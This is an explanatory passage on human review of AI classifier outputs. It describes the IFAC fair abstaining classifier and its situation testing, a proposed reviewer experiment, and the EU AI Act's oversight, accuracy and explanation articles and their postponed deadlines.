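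People may also fail to work out useful rules. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants looked at examples and described where a simulated AI was reliable. Only half of their descriptions were accurate. Participants who gave accurate descriptions made significantly better decisions afterwards, but they may also have been more careful or more skilled in general.

These experiments concern a slightly different task from auditing. Their rules identify cases where the AI is more or less accurate than a person, and the person has to answer every case. A reviewer of catalogue records decides whether to reverse an output that has already been flagged. LearnRisk's year rule may help more with that decision than a rule about when to trust the AI, because it gives the reviewer something to check in the records.

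Researchers could test this directly by giving four groups of reviewers the same outputs. One group would see only the outputs, and the other three would also see risk scores, reasons, or both. Because every group would check the same outputs, any benefit would come from better judgements, not from a better choice of what to check. The researchers would need to count correct outputs that reviewers reversed as well as errors they caught, since a persuasive reason could increase both. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 70% to 80% would take about 290 independent judgements of wrong outputs per group, and more if each reviewer judged many outputs.

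### Reasons for withholding unfair decisions

A review process based on confidence can improve overall accuracy while making some groups worse off. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found this with a classifier that predicted whether people had high or low incomes. When the least confident outputs were withheld, the share of high earners wrongly labelled as low earners fell among white men but rose in the other groups.

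The Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier (IFAC) withholds outputs that look unfair as well as those that are uncertain. It first searches for groups that the classifier treats differently. If the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with the same degree, the selective lift is the difference, 50 percentage points. IFAC keeps a rule describing such a difference only if the difference is statistically significant and the opposite prediction is more common for the comparison group.

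If a person falls under such a rule, IFAC makes a second, more individual check called situation testing. It searches the training data for the ten most similar people from a reference group, here white men, and the ten most similar from all other groups. If eight of the ten white men had high incomes and only three of the others did, the difference would be 0.5. The check fails when the difference exceeds a limit, which Lenders and colleagues set at 0.3.

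IFAC then decides what to do with the output. It uses separate confidence thresholds for outputs that look fair and those that look unfair.

| Fairness checks | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No unfairness found | Keep the output | Withhold it |
| Unfairness found | Withhold it | Reverse it |

The reversals happen without human review. Lenders and colleagues argue that an output that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. Reversals also limit the number of cases people have to review. In the main experiments, IFAC could withhold 20% of the outputs and gave priority to those that looked unfair.

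With a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the share of high earners labelled as low earners differed between groups by up to 0.4 under ordinary withholding and up to 0.2 under IFAC. Accuracy on the accepted outputs was 83% with ordinary withholding and 80% with IFAC, compared with 78% when no outputs were withheld. On a second dataset, about whether criminal defendants would reoffend, the two methods were equally accurate, and IFAC again reduced the differences between groups, though by less.

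Reviewers receive the rule and the similar cases as reasons for withholding the prediction. Lenders and colleagues describe two Black women in their thirties who worked in management and for whom the classifier predicted low incomes. In both cases, most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men similar to the first woman had more education and worked longer hours than she did, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. The second woman had the same education and working hours as the men similar to her, so a reviewer might override her prediction.

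These reasons are easier to question than a confidence score, because a reviewer can judge whether the comparison is reasonable. But Lenders and colleagues did not test them with reviewers, and they recommend user studies. The measured improvements also cover only the outputs that IFAC did not withhold, so the fairness of the whole process depends on what people do with the withheld ones.

An unfair output can also be a correct prediction. In the income data, the true class is what a person earned. If an employer underpaid the second woman, "low income" may be correct, and overriding it would misstate her pay. Overriding it could still be right if someone were using the prediction to decide what she deserved to earn. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the task is to predict the existing outcome or to make a fair decision.

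### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can prevent people from getting a loan. Three of the law's articles are relevant to this section.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a system's instructions must state its accuracy.

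Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. Prighter's *Article 86* reproduces the text, which covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

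None of these articles mentions misprediction detection or requires a risk score for individual outputs. Such a score could still support the oversight required by Article 14, and checking a random sample of outputs could show whether the accuracy stated under Article 15 still holds in use. A LearnRisk rule would be less suitable for Article 86, because a reason to doubt an output doesn't explain how the output contributed to a decision. Lenders and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how human oversight should work in practice.

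The requirements in Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

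Systems already in use by the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. But if they are intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the law, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. Its effect before December 2027 is less certain, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the EU's data protection law doesn't already give a person the right to an explanation.

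Technical standards may eventually give more detailed guidance on oversight and accuracy. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated. That standard covers quality management.
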